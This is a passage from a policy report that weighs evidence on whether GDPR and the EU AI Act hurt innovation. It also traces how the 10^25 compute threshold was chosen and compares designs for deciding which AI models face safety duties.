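Most companies affected by GDPR are neither start-ups nor app developers. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a global cloud-computing company to compare its EU customers with similar American ones. After GDPR, the EU companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing, relative to the American ones.

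Companies' behaviour was consistent with a 20% rise in the cost of data. But that raised total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.5%, because most companies spend little on data compared with computation. A company with €10 million in production costs would pay an extra €10,000 to €50,000 a year.

Those figures imply that data makes up roughly 0.5% to 2.5% of a typical company's costs. For an AI developer that spends 20% of its budget on data, the same price rise would add about 4% to its costs. GDPR could therefore add little to most companies' costs but be a real burden on the companies people mean when they talk about innovation.

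The records come from one cloud company, so a customer that moved its files to a competitor would appear to have deleted them. Storing less personal data was also one of GDPR's aims, and it doesn't necessarily reduce innovation. A shop that deletes ten years of old customer addresses, for example, becomes less "data-intensive" but can still develop new products as well as before.

The table sets out the main results on GDPR.

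| Study | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, published version | EU and American start-ups | 26.1% fewer monthly deals | Covers less than a year after the law took effect; money may have moved between regions |
| Follow-up summarised by NBER | EU and American deals, by the investor's home | 21% fewer US-led deals in the EU; no significant fall among EU investors | Ends in 2019, when the effect was already easing |
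| Janßen and colleagues | Google's store before and after | Launches down 47.2%; about a third of apps gone | No control group; Google was removing apps too |
| Demirer and colleagues | EU and American customers of one cloud company | 26% less storage, 15% less processing; production costs up 0.1% to 0.5% | Measures the use of data, not innovation |

### Early studies of the AI Act

Studies of the AI Act look mostly at reactions to its announcement. The most optimistic, *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), counts applications to the European Patent Office. It reports that European patents in core AI technology grew by 97.9% and American ones by 78.6%.

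This is weak evidence about the Act because the "after" period is a single year, 2021, when the Commission had only just proposed the law. No company had duties under it yet, and some of the inventions must have been under way before the proposal. The result shows only that the proposal didn't cause an immediate collapse in patenting.

Tomić and Dragičević's results on GDPR cover more years but depend on which patents they count. Applications for privacy technology grew by 22.6% in the EU and 47.4% in the United States. Among the applications they treat as high-quality, those with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three, growth was 70.9% in the EU and 44.2% in the United States. But European companies are close to other countries, so international teams may reflect geography as much as quality. The patents also cover computer security and cryptography, which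 a privacy law gives companies a reason to buy, so their growth is little evidence of how GDPR affected other businesses, such as advertising start-ups that closed.

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund paper, examined how share prices moved when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Shares in companies with a deep presence in the EU and fast-growing AI teams earned higher returns than others. The effect was stronger for companies in high-risk areas of AI and for those with compliance experience.

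This result is compatible with the claim that the Act harms business. A share price reflects expected profits, and a company's profits can rise because its competitors struggle. The paper also found that such companies increased the share of revenue they earned in the EU when their competitors were less established there, as critics who call regulation a moat would predict.

*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined six years of data on medical devices that use AI and found no sustained, statistically significant change in approvals or patents after the Act's announcement. But medical devices already needed approval under other laws, so the Act added less regulation for their makers than it would for a company that sells hiring software.

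Surveys give a gloomier picture. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* reports one in which a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% said they hadn't. The main reasons were safety checks and data handling, which has as much to do with GDPR as with the AI Act. The survey also can't show whether the features were any good, since it would also count a developer who removed a tool that guessed users' health from their messages.

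### What a cost forecast assumes

Until companies have to comply with the high-risk rules, any figure for their total cost is a forecast, and it depends heavily on how many systems the forecaster expects the rules to cover. Suppose European companies spend €20 billion a year on AI systems, and compliance adds 15% to the cost of a high-risk one. If every system were high-risk, the bill would be

€20 billion × 0.15 = €3 billion a year.

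If only a tenth of the spending goes to high-risk systems, the estimated cost falls from €3 billion to €300 million. The forecaster must also decide how much of the work companies would have done without the law. A bank, for example, already tests its credit-scoring software because bad scores lose it money. If companies already do half of what the Act requires, the extra cost falls to €150 million. Most of the difference comes from the share of systems that count as high-risk, which is also the assumption headline writers are most likely to leave out.

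A forecast of this kind can be too low as well, because a start-up that abandons a product has no compliance bill.

### Products that companies held back

Delayed products are the most visible drawback of European rules, and critics often cite them against the AI Act, but the companies mostly attribute them to other laws. In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from EU customers because of the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open their products to competitors. When Meta withheld its multimodal model that summer, its main difficulty was with using Europeans' data for training under GDPR. Tomić and Dragičević note that Elon Musk has repeatedly named GDPR as the reason his social network X restricts the use of EU data to train AI. Repealing the AI Act would not have removed the obstacle in any of these cases.

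When a company blames EU rules for a delayed launch, its explanation may be self-serving, since the delay annoys customers and puts pressure on regulators. Launch dates in Britain provide a rough check, because Britain has a data-protection law much like GDPR but is not covered by the Digital Markets Act. Apple Intelligence reached British iPhones in December 2024 and EU iPhones the following spring, which fits Apple's explanation that the Digital Markets Act was behind the delay. If a company blamed GDPR for withholding a product from the EU but launched it in Britain, its explanation would be harder to believe.

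The harm from a delay also depends on how long it lasts and what is delayed. EU customers waited a few months longer than British ones for features that many people could do without. A similar delay to a tool that detects cancer would be much more serious. Nobody has a full list of delayed products, so it is unclear what is typical.

### How a threshold changes behaviour

A rule can affect companies that don't have to follow it. French labour law becomes much more burdensome once a company has 50 employees. In *The impact of regulation on innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) found that a smaller fraction of French companies just below that threshold innovated than one would expect from companies of similar size. Rising demand for a company's products normally gives it a reason to innovate, but the companies just below the threshold responded less to it.

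Rules that apply above a certain number of employees can discourage small improvements while leaving large ones worthwhile. Suppose a company with 49 employees could improve its product, hire three more people and earn an extra €40,000 a year. If crossing the threshold costs €60,000 a year, the company would lose money on the improvement, so it stays at 49. An invention that let it grow to 200 employees and earn an extra €2 million would still be well worth the cost.

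Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rule lowers innovation across the French economy by 5.7%. In an earlier version of the paper, where the figure was 5.4%, they found that the harm was limited to incremental innovation. They attributed four-fifths of the welfare loss to companies innovating less, and the rest mainly to companies staying small or never starting.

The 5.7% figure comes from an economic model that the researchers fitted to the data, and it concerns labour law, so it would be wrong to apply it to the AI Act. Other regulatory thresholds can also give companies an incentive to stay below them, and its strength depends on what a company gains by crossing.

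California's $500 million revenue threshold should cause little distortion of this kind. Suppose the heavier duties cost a developer $5 million a year, and it keeps 20% of its revenue as profit. If its revenue grows from $490 million to $520 million, it earns an extra $6 million in profit, which covers the duties. Only a company that expected to stop growing just above the threshold would have a reason to stay below it.

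A compute threshold is easier to avoid. A developer planning a training run of 1.05 × 10^25 operations can use 10% less data and finish at 9.45 × 10^24, just below the European threshold. The model would be slightly weaker, but few customers would notice. The Commission could still designate such a model individually, which makes avoidance less attractive. Researchers could look for such avoidance by checking whether unusually many models fall just below 10^25, provided developers' figures are accurate enough.

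### Other reasons for Europe's lag

The EU was spending a smaller share of its GDP on research and development than the United States long before GDPR took effect in 2018. According to Tomić and Dragičević, the gap was 0.82 percentage points in 2005 and 1.40 points in 2023. It widened gradually and did not widen faster when the EU adopted any of the laws they examined. GDPR can't have caused the gap that existed in 2005, although it could have slowed Europe's efforts to close it.

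Tomić and Dragičević tried to work out what did cause it, using data from 33 countries between 2005 and 2023. They put the share that regulation explains at 1.7%, with a 95% interval from −4.0% to 9.7%. The other shares were

- 51% for fragmented capital markets
- 48% for the mix of industries, since the EU has fewer high-tech companies
- 34% for public spending on research
- 12% for the depth of venture capital
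- 8% for the size and integration of the market.

These shares add up to about 155% because the factors overlap. A country with deep capital markets tends to have more high-tech companies too, and the method can't fully separate the two. Regulation is measured with an OECD index of how much governments restrict competition in product markets generally, which a strict privacy law might barely change. The 1.7% figure is therefore evidence against blaming European regulation in general, but it provides almost no evidence about GDPR or the AI Act.

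Regulation may have partly caused some of the other factors. If GDPR drove away American investors, as the venture capital studies suggest, the calculation would attribute part of GDPR's effect to shallow venture capital. But a common EU rulebook can also reduce fragmentation, even as it adds to a company's paperwork.

A shortage of capital is nonetheless the best-supported of the rival explanations. NBER reports that American venture funds have raised about $800 billion more than European ones since 2013. This gap matters more now that AI attracts nearly half of the world's venture capital, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025). A European founder who needs €500 million to train a model has few local investors to ask, regardless of how AI is regulated.

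The evidence on talent is less clear. Tomić and Dragičević found that in 2022, inventors living in the United States contributed the equivalent of about 98 AI patents to EU applicants, while inventors living in the EU contributed about 77 to American applicants. They conclude that there is a reverse brain drain in AI, contrary to the common complaint that American companies patent what Europeans invent.

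That conclusion goes too far, because the data record where inventors live, not where they come from. A researcher who trained in Warsaw and moved to California counts as an American inventor, although the complaint is about people like her. The number of EU inventions that American companies patented had also more than doubled since 2018.

Energy prices and computing capacity could matter a great deal for training large models, which requires big data centres with cheap, reliable power. Comparing European countries could help to test this. The AI Act is the same in Sweden and Germany, but electricity is usually cheaper in Sweden. If developers build data centres in Sweden and avoid Germany, the Act can't explain the difference. If they avoid both, energy prices are a less likely explanation, and regulation, capital or a shortage of customers is a more likely one.

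### Data that could separate the explanations

Comparing companies covered by the AI Act's high-risk list with similar companies outside it is a better test of whether the rules reduce innovation than another comparison between Europe and the United States. The list includes credit-scoring tools but not fraud-detection tools. Companies that build either kind of tool hire similar engineers, buy the same computing power and seek money from the same investors. From December 2027, the main legal difference between them will be whether the high-risk duties apply.

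Suppose launches of credit-scoring tools in the EU then fall from 40 a year to 30, while launches of fraud-detection tools fall from 40 to 36. Scarce capital or expensive energy could explain a loss of four launches in each group, but not the other six lost in credit scoring. Researchers could check American launches to see whether credit scoring had become less popular everywhere. They would also have to ask founders whether they had switched from credit scoring to fraud detection. If three had, the true loss would be smaller than six.

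To do this, researchers need to start counting before the duties apply, and probably before 2021, because some companies may have changed their plans as soon as the Commission proposed the Act. They should count products and companies as well as money. Very large deals made up about 73% of the value of global AI investment, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), so one deal can change a continent's total. The definition of Europe also affects the results. In the same paper, IT infrastructure received 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but only 28% when the count included just EU member states.

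Companies hold some of the missing information. Google could publish how many apps it removed in 2018 and why, which would do much to settle the argument over the missing apps. Developers could report when each product became available in each country and which law, if any, delayed it. Regulators could ask the companies for this information.

The same studies should also measure what the rules achieve. For hiring software, researchers could compare how often tools shortlist equally qualified men and women before and after the duties begin. To see whether any improvement would have happened without the Act, they could do the same for workplace tools outside the list, such as software that randomly assigns shifts to existing staff.

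## Does technical knowledge in government make the difference?

Legislators had scientific advice on the AI Act from the start, but most of the early preparation concerned uses of AI such as hiring and policing. They wrote the rules for general-purpose models late, lowered the draft compute threshold tenfold within eight days, and had scientists study that part of the law closely only after agreeing on it. This history supports a narrower complaint than the one often made by people who blame European rules for lost innovation, which is that the people who wrote the rules didn't understand AI.

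### A law drafted before ChatGPT

The European Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020, consulted the public until June and presented its draft law in April 2021. Parliament set up a special committee on AI, which began work in September 2020 and held hearings with experts. Its chair, Dragoș Tudorache, later became one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act. He says they also talked to the American standards agency NIST so that European and American definitions would match.

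Peter Ide-Kostic, a parliamentary official who worked on AI law, says in Lin's *The Frontiers of Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024) that neither the Commission's draft nor the committee's report dealt with general-purpose models. He says Parliament decided to regulate them mainly because of the impact of ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators.

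But some of them had seen the gap before then. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reports that Parliament was debating general-purpose AI by the summer of 2022. Tudorache recalls in Lin's interviews that such systems were difficult to fit into the draft because it sorted systems by purpose, and a language processor had no risky purpose of its own. The Council, which represents the member states, left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, says this followed intense lobbying by large technology companies to place the duties on the businesses that use their models. If so, better-informed officials might have left the same gap.

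### Where the 10^25 line came from

The number emerged in the last weeks of the negotiations. In October 2023, Google (2023) told negotiators that thresholds based on compute, training data or users were unsuitable and instead proposed a code of practice for the most advanced models. Tudorache and his fellow negotiator, Brando Benifei, drafted four criteria with firm thresholds for a meeting on 9 November, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*. France, Germany and Italy then backed self-regulation. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributes their change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies. Technology's Legal Edge (2023) reports that the Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November.

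Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, sent the member states a version dated 28 November (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). It set the compute threshold at 10^26 and added a second threshold of 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The 10^26 figure most likely came from President Biden's executive order, which had used it a month earlier.

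By 6 December, the day the final talks opened, the compute threshold was 10^25. That figure appears in *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a revision of the Commission's compromise that also drops the business-user threshold. The text doesn't record who changed the number or why.

| Proposal during the 2023 talks | Compute threshold | Models above it at the time |
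|---|---|---|
| RCG, a research group on catastrophic risks | 10^24 | Seven |
| Spanish presidency, 28 November | 10^26 | None known |
| Revised compromise, 6 December | 10^25 | GPT-4 and perhaps a few others |

The last entry is an estimate from *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* by the legal scholar Hacker (2023), who thought the threshold was too high. The table suggests that negotiators chose 10^25 because it would cover the best-known model of the day and 10^26 would not. According to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply*, the Commission told journalists after the deal that the criterion was meant to include important generative models. Asked to be more specific, it said companies were "best placed to make this assessment".

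If a law is meant to cover the leading models, it is reasonable to choose a compute threshold that does so. But that choice requires only a list of models and their estimated compute, not a study of when models become dangerous.

The drafts also show signs of haste. The November version listed three conditions for classifying a model as a systemic risk but left unclear whether a model had to meet one or all of them. The December version added the word "any", but deleted one of the three conditions without renumbering a reference. Point (b) therefore referred to itself, covering models with capabilities equivalent to those in "points a) and b)". The final Act corrected this. Negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models within the first 22 hours of the final talks, according to Agence Europe.

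Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in Parliament, later said in GZERO Media's *Europe's AI Act*, "We wanted to be first with a flashy AI law." He also said that legislators had designed the law to evolve. Whether the compute threshold evolves now depends on the Commission.

### Good advice, no decision

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, had supported the legislative work since 2020. After the deal in December 2023, it began an internal study with two outside experts on the technical points in the general-purpose chapter that needed clarifying. One conclusion was that more research was needed. The centre then assembled 15 external experts, who worked from September 2024 to June 2025 and produced six reports.

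One of these, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), recommends using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. By the estimates described earlier, about 30 models had exceeded 10^25 by April 2025. The report therefore proposes raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly, as Ansari notes.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their advice may not last long. They write that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, because reasoning models have since weakened the link between a model's initial training and its abilities. Even a threshold of 10^26 may soon cover too many models for their purpose. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 24 models will exceed it by the end of 2026.

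The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and governments have asked it to. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that France wanted an update before the duties began in August 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update in April 2026. The consolidated law of July 2026 kept the threshold at 10^25.

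By then the Commission had the legal power, a detailed study and a specific recommendation, so lack of expertise can't be the whole reason the threshold didn't change. Waiting is defensible because companies need to know which rules apply, and each change would make that less certain. Erben and colleagues also say that science alone can't determine which models the threshold should cover, because the answer depends on what the regulation is for. The Commission still has to choose between tracking the leading models, which means raising the threshold, and tracking a fixed level of danger, which means lowering it.

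### The postponed rules and the code of practice

The European rules that legislators prepared for longest have run into the most trouble. The high-risk list was part of the original design, which went through a public consultation and years of hearings. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, and the rest in August 2027. But the European Commission was months late with guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and the technical standards for companies were late too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law that moved the dates. It said consultations during 2025 had revealed "implementation challenges".

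Parliament and the governments first negotiated the delay on 26 March 2026, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin reports that they reached a provisional deal on 7 May, which was less than three months before the old deadline. By then, a company that had prepared on time had already spent money that a company betting on a delay had saved. The new dates are 16 months later for listed uses such as hiring and 12 months later for AI in regulated products.

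The duties for general-purpose models, which legislators had written in a hurry, began on time in August 2025. One reason is that the Act left the details to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with contributions from nearly 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version in July, more than two months late but just before the duties began. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

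The code turns the Act's general duties into steps a developer can follow. Before a major release, signatories must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must set measurable limits in advance, check the model against them and, with some exceptions, have outside evaluators test it. Most of the leading American developers signed the code, which suggests they found these requirements workable. They may also have signed because it lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

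This is some evidence that expertise helps, but the comparison isn't fair because standards for the high-risk rules are harder to write, whoever writes them. They have to work for the company in Lyon with its CV-screening tool and for thousands of others in hospitals, schools and banks, while the code had to work for a few rich companies with large research teams.

### Able agencies with secret criteria

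The American framework under Executive Order 14409 tests the opposite case. The order put the National Security Agency, whose technical skill is not in dispute, in charge of choosing which models to cover. On 3 August 2026 the White House said the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

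By then the government had already intervened in two releases. Around 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed the order, Anthropic suspended its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the suspension to an export-control directive from the Department of Commerce. Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable 5 on 1 July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached the public only after two weeks of restricted access (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

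An export rule can shut down a product at home as well as abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether foreign employees or contractors could reach the suspended models through office software or programming tools. A developer with millions of users would find it hard to check everyone's nationality, which may be why Anthropic suspended access for all its users.

The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing, and the directive was consistent with this because it came from the Commerce Department's separate powers over exports. But this distinction offers little reassurance to a developer deciding whether to take part in the voluntary scheme, because the government offering the review has shown that it can take a model off the market within days.

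De Mooy, a policy consultant who supports security reviews in principle, objects that neither developers nor their customers could have predicted these decisions. There were no published criteria for shutting down a model or restoring access to it. Universities, hospitals and banks that had built services on Anthropic's models lost them without warning. About 100 organisations have approved early access to new models, and the government hasn't published how it chose them.

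De Mooy points out that American export rules for encryption long combined secrecy with predictability. The government published the key length at which controls began, so companies could work out whether they were covered, but it kept its assessment methods classified. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because anyone can count the bits in a key. Given a published line such as "can attack a defended network without help", a developer would know what to test for but would still have to guess how the NSA would test for it.

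Secrecy also favours the companies that saw the draft. Suppose two developers plan similar models, and only one knows roughly what the government will test. That company can run the tests itself during training and schedule its launch around a review. However skilled the NSA is, the other company may not learn that it needs a review until its model is finished and the advertising is booked.

### Testing institutes that can't insist

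Britain's AISI has published more than most government testers, including the number of test runs, which lets outsiders work out how uncertain its results are. Its American equivalent, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests developers' models. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments days after Trump signed the order. Congress, customers and other researchers will learn less from CAISI's staff as a result, even if the staff know as much as before.

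Britain gave the task force that became AISI £100 million in 2023, while Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. If an experienced engineer costs $300,000 a year, $10 million would pay for about 33 engineers for one year, fewer than a leading developer can put on one model, and would leave nothing for computing.

The main limit on AISI is that developers can refuse to let it test their models, and more money can't fix that. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute a chance to test it first, even though AISI had tested the earlier Mythos Preview in detail and had the skill and experience to examine the new model. The refusal shows that a country can have an excellent testing team and still be unable to test an important model before its release. It doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

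The EU has more legal power. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* describes the commentator Farrell's argument that the AI Act covers cyber risks over a model's whole life, including its initial training. This would let the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, seek some oversight of Mythos if Anthropic planned to offer it in the EU. Farrell recommends combining British-style technical skill with European legal power. The same issue carried a call from 35 organisations and researchers for the AI Office to set up its Advisory Forum, one of the bodies meant to bring in outside knowledge.

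### Expertise that comes from the companies

Much of the relevant knowledge is inside the companies that regulators want to oversee, and it is reasonable to worry that officials who draw on it will be swayed by the companies' interests. Officials may hire people from these companies who hope to return, or rely on the companies to explain what is technically possible. In a 2023 paper, Google gave negotiators technical advice and also asked for rules that would have been easier on Google.

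Even independent experts depend on the companies for information. Erben and colleagues report that, of the companies building reasoning models, only DeepSeek had published detailed information about its training methods. They based part of their guidance on informal conversations with employees of AI companies. Their main recommendation was a higher threshold, which industry had also asked for.

That overlap doesn't prove capture. A threshold meant for the 10 to 20 most advanced models has to rise as more models pass it, whoever benefits. Outside experts also disagree about the threshold. RCG wanted one a hundred times lower than Erben and colleagues recommend. A regulator who hears only from people with access to the laboratories will miss that disagreement.

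Drafting the code of practice led to a more serious dispute. In March 2025, Benifei and other current and former lawmakers complained that a draft had made some model tests voluntary, including tests for discrimination and the spread of disinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that they feared developers with extreme political views could distort European elections. The final code lists four risks that developers must assess, including harmful manipulation but not discrimination. Developers must also look for other risks to fundamental rights.

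Whether discrimination should be regulated alongside biological weapons is partly a technical question, because it depends on how much of the harm comes from the model and how much from its use. It is also a political question about which harms deserve the most attention. Experts on cyberattacks have no special authority on the political question, and people who come from frontier laboratories may give more weight to the risks their former colleagues study.

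Regulators can depend less on favours from contacts at AI companies if the law requires developers to document how they trained a model and hand over the records on request. The agency still needs staff who understand the records. Public budgets can pay for a few, and universities can supply some who have never worked for a developer. Publishing who advised on a rule, and what they recommended, would let others check whether the advice favoured anyone.

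### How to tell whether expertise improves rules

None of these cases isolates the effect of expertise, because Britain, the EU and the United States also differ in their laws, their politics and the companies they host.

California and New York may soon provide a better comparison. They cover the same large developers, but New York will have a dedicated office while California relies on its Office of Emergency Services. Researchers could give an independent panel 20 incident reports that both states received and ask whether each state noticed missing information, whether it asked the right follow-up question, and how long it took. If New York's office did no better, its extra staff would be hard to justify.

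Comparing the companies' behaviour in the two states would be less useful, because a developer that fixes a security problem to meet New York's demands also fixes it for Californians.

A regulator could also test its own experts by comparing their choices with a compute threshold. Suppose developers plan to train 50 large models next year. Before anyone tests the models, technical staff use the developers' plans to pick which ones deserve extra scrutiny, and the regulator separately lists those above a compute threshold. Independent testers later find a dangerous ability in ten of the models, and each method had picked nine of those ten.

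| | Models selected | Dangerous models caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| Technical staff | 15 | 9 | 6 |

The staff would have spared 15 harmless models from extra duties without missing any additional dangerous ones. If they had caught only five dangerous models, their judgement would have made the rule worse, whatever their qualifications. One year's results could be luck, so the regulator would need to repeat the exercise. It would also have to record the staff's choices in advance, because almost anyone can explain afterwards why a model was dangerous.

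The American government could run this test on its classified criteria, but outsiders couldn't check the result. Congress could ask an inspector general with security clearance to run the test and to publish how often the NSA's judgement was right, without revealing what it had tested.

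## Designs that limit both over- and under-regulation

Even expert officials have to apply the trigger the legislature wrote, and any single trigger will cover some harmless systems or miss some dangerous ones. A legislature can reduce these errors by combining triggers and making early decisions easy to correct.

### Five systems under four rules

The table applies four rules to five invented systems. It assumes that the large laboratory earns more than $500 million a year, and that the capability test is always right and covers both cyberattacks and biological weapons. The use-based rule lists emergency triage, as the AI Act does.

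| System | Danger | EU systemic-risk presumption | SB 53 | Capability test | Use-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory's general-purpose model, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Expert cyber ability | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Video generator, 3 × 10^25 FLOP | No dangerous ability | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Small developer's open-weight model, 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Same expert cyber ability | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
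| Biological design model, 10^22 FLOP | Could help design a weapon | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Hospital triage tool, 10^15 FLOP | Ranks some urgent patients too low | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Errors against the rule's own aim | | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The European presumption is meant to identify general-purpose models that pose large-scale risks, but it covers the harmless video generator and misses the open-weight model. Someone who thinks convincing fake videos are a systemic risk would count only the missed open-weight model as an error. SB 53 also misses that model, an error that California's legislature knowingly accepted to spare smaller companies. Missing the biological model isn't an error for either law, because both deal only with general-purpose models.

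The error count changes if a single law must cover all four dangerous systems and exempt the video generator. By that standard, the European presumption misclassifies four systems, SB 53 and the use-based rule misclassify three each, and the capability test misclassifies one. A law that combined the capability test with the use-based rule would misclassify none.

That result depends on giving a perfect test to every system. The American government's classified benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so it would miss the biological model. Written questions would probably miss it too, because a model that produces genetic sequences can't answer them.

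### Testing only what a cheap filter selects

A two-stage rule uses compute or another easily checked measure to decide which models to test, and imposes heavy duties only if the test finds a dangerous ability. With a filter at 10^25 FLOP, both the laboratory's model and the video generator would be tested. The laboratory would then have to add safeguards, while the video company would only have to pay for the test. This removes the over-inclusion error, but the rule still misses the open-weight model because nobody tests it.

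A good test can't make up for a poor filter. If the filter selects 80% of dangerous models and the test detects 90% of those, the rule catches

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

of them, and even a perfect test would raise this only to 80%. False alarms are easier to correct. If the filter selects 30% of harmless models and the test wrongly flags 5% of those, only 1.5% of harmless models face heavy duties. The filter should therefore be loose, since the test can release a harmless model but can't find a dangerous one that it never receives.

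How low the filter should be set depends partly on how people run the models. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. With a filter at 10^24, the open-weight model would also go to testing.

A lower compute threshold means more models to test. Suppose developers release 150 models a year between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, two of them dangerous, and a full test costs $500,000. Fully testing all 150 would cost $75 million, or $37.5 million for each dangerous model found. A regulator could instead run a short automated test on every model for $20,000 each, then fully test the ten with the highest scores. That would cost $8 million, or $4 million for each dangerous model found, provided the short test ranked both dangerous models in the top ten.

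The biological model would still not be covered, and it would also have fallen below Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations. A filter based on training data could select it, for example by covering any model trained mainly on the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. But many university laboratories build such models, so the test would have to be cheap.

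The EU AI Act corrects errors differently. The provider of the video generator can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate the open-weight model individually. The provider has the burden of persuading the Commission that its model is an exception. Designation requires somebody to notice the danger, and by then thousands of people may have downloaded the open-weight model. Neither procedure applies to the biological model, because both cover only general-purpose models. SB 53 has no equivalent of either.

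De Mooy would keep compute as a first screen but add other signals, including whether the developer plans to publish the weights, how widely people use the model and whether later training has materially changed it. The plan to publish is especially useful because the developer knows it in advance. A law could require a test of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP before the developer releases its weights, and set a higher threshold for models that stay on the developer's own servers.

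### When duties should begin

When a duty should take effect depends on when the harm could happen and whether anyone could undo it. Suppose the large laboratory starts training its model on 1 March, finishes on 1 July, and uses it internally until releasing it on 1 November. If a rule required no safety measures until release, the laboratory could go eight months without any. For the last four of those months, employees would be using a finished model with expert cyber ability, and a thief could steal a working copy.

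Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so duties that apply before training have to depend on planned compute or the size of the company. These duties should also be light, because some training runs fail and most models turn out to be harmless. Notifying the regulator and securing the weights are less burdensome than a full safety assessment. Even a compute threshold can take effect late if the law counts training done after pre-training. For example, a developer that uses 9.5 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and then 6 × 10^24 in reinforcement learning crosses 10^26 only near the end.

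The natural time for the first full test is the start of internal use, because the model exists by then and people are beginning to rely on it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, so a duty to test that began only at release could have come too late. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover internal use, arguing that a model can cause harm even if its developer never offers it to customers. But requiring official approval for every internal experiment would slow ordinary research, including safety research. A legislature could instead require the test only when the developer gives a model access to sensitive systems or lets more than a small team use it.

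Duties at release can be lighter for a model that the company can still withdraw. For the open-weight model, any duty meant to prevent misuse has to take effect before publication. The hospital tool's risk depends on the patients and staff at each hospital, so each hospital should check the tool before relying on it and keep checking while it is in use.

### Disclosure and incident reports first

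SB 53 starts with duties that cost relatively little and produce evidence for later rules. The amount of evidence depends on whom the law covers. Ziosi and colleagues argue that choices such as whom to cover, how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

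A law can apply different duties to different groups of companies. Maintaining a safety framework costs money every year, while a duty to report incidents costs almost nothing until one occurs. Suppose 40 companies have models above 10^25 FLOP, and each has one reportable incident every four years. At $50,000 per report, reporting would cost them a total of $500,000 a year. Maintaining frameworks at $2 million per company would cost them $80 million a year. A legislature could therefore apply the reporting duty to many more companies than the framework duty.

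SB 53 partly follows this logic, because developers below its revenue threshold must report incidents but don't have to write a framework. However, it requires neither from a developer whose models were all trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If criminals used the hypothetical open-weight model to attack a power company, the model's developer would have no duty under SB 53 to report the attack.

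Disclosure also relies on the developer to describe its own conduct. The developer may publish a vague framework, or promise tests and then carry them out badly. Someone with access to the records has to check, so later proposals have added auditors.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

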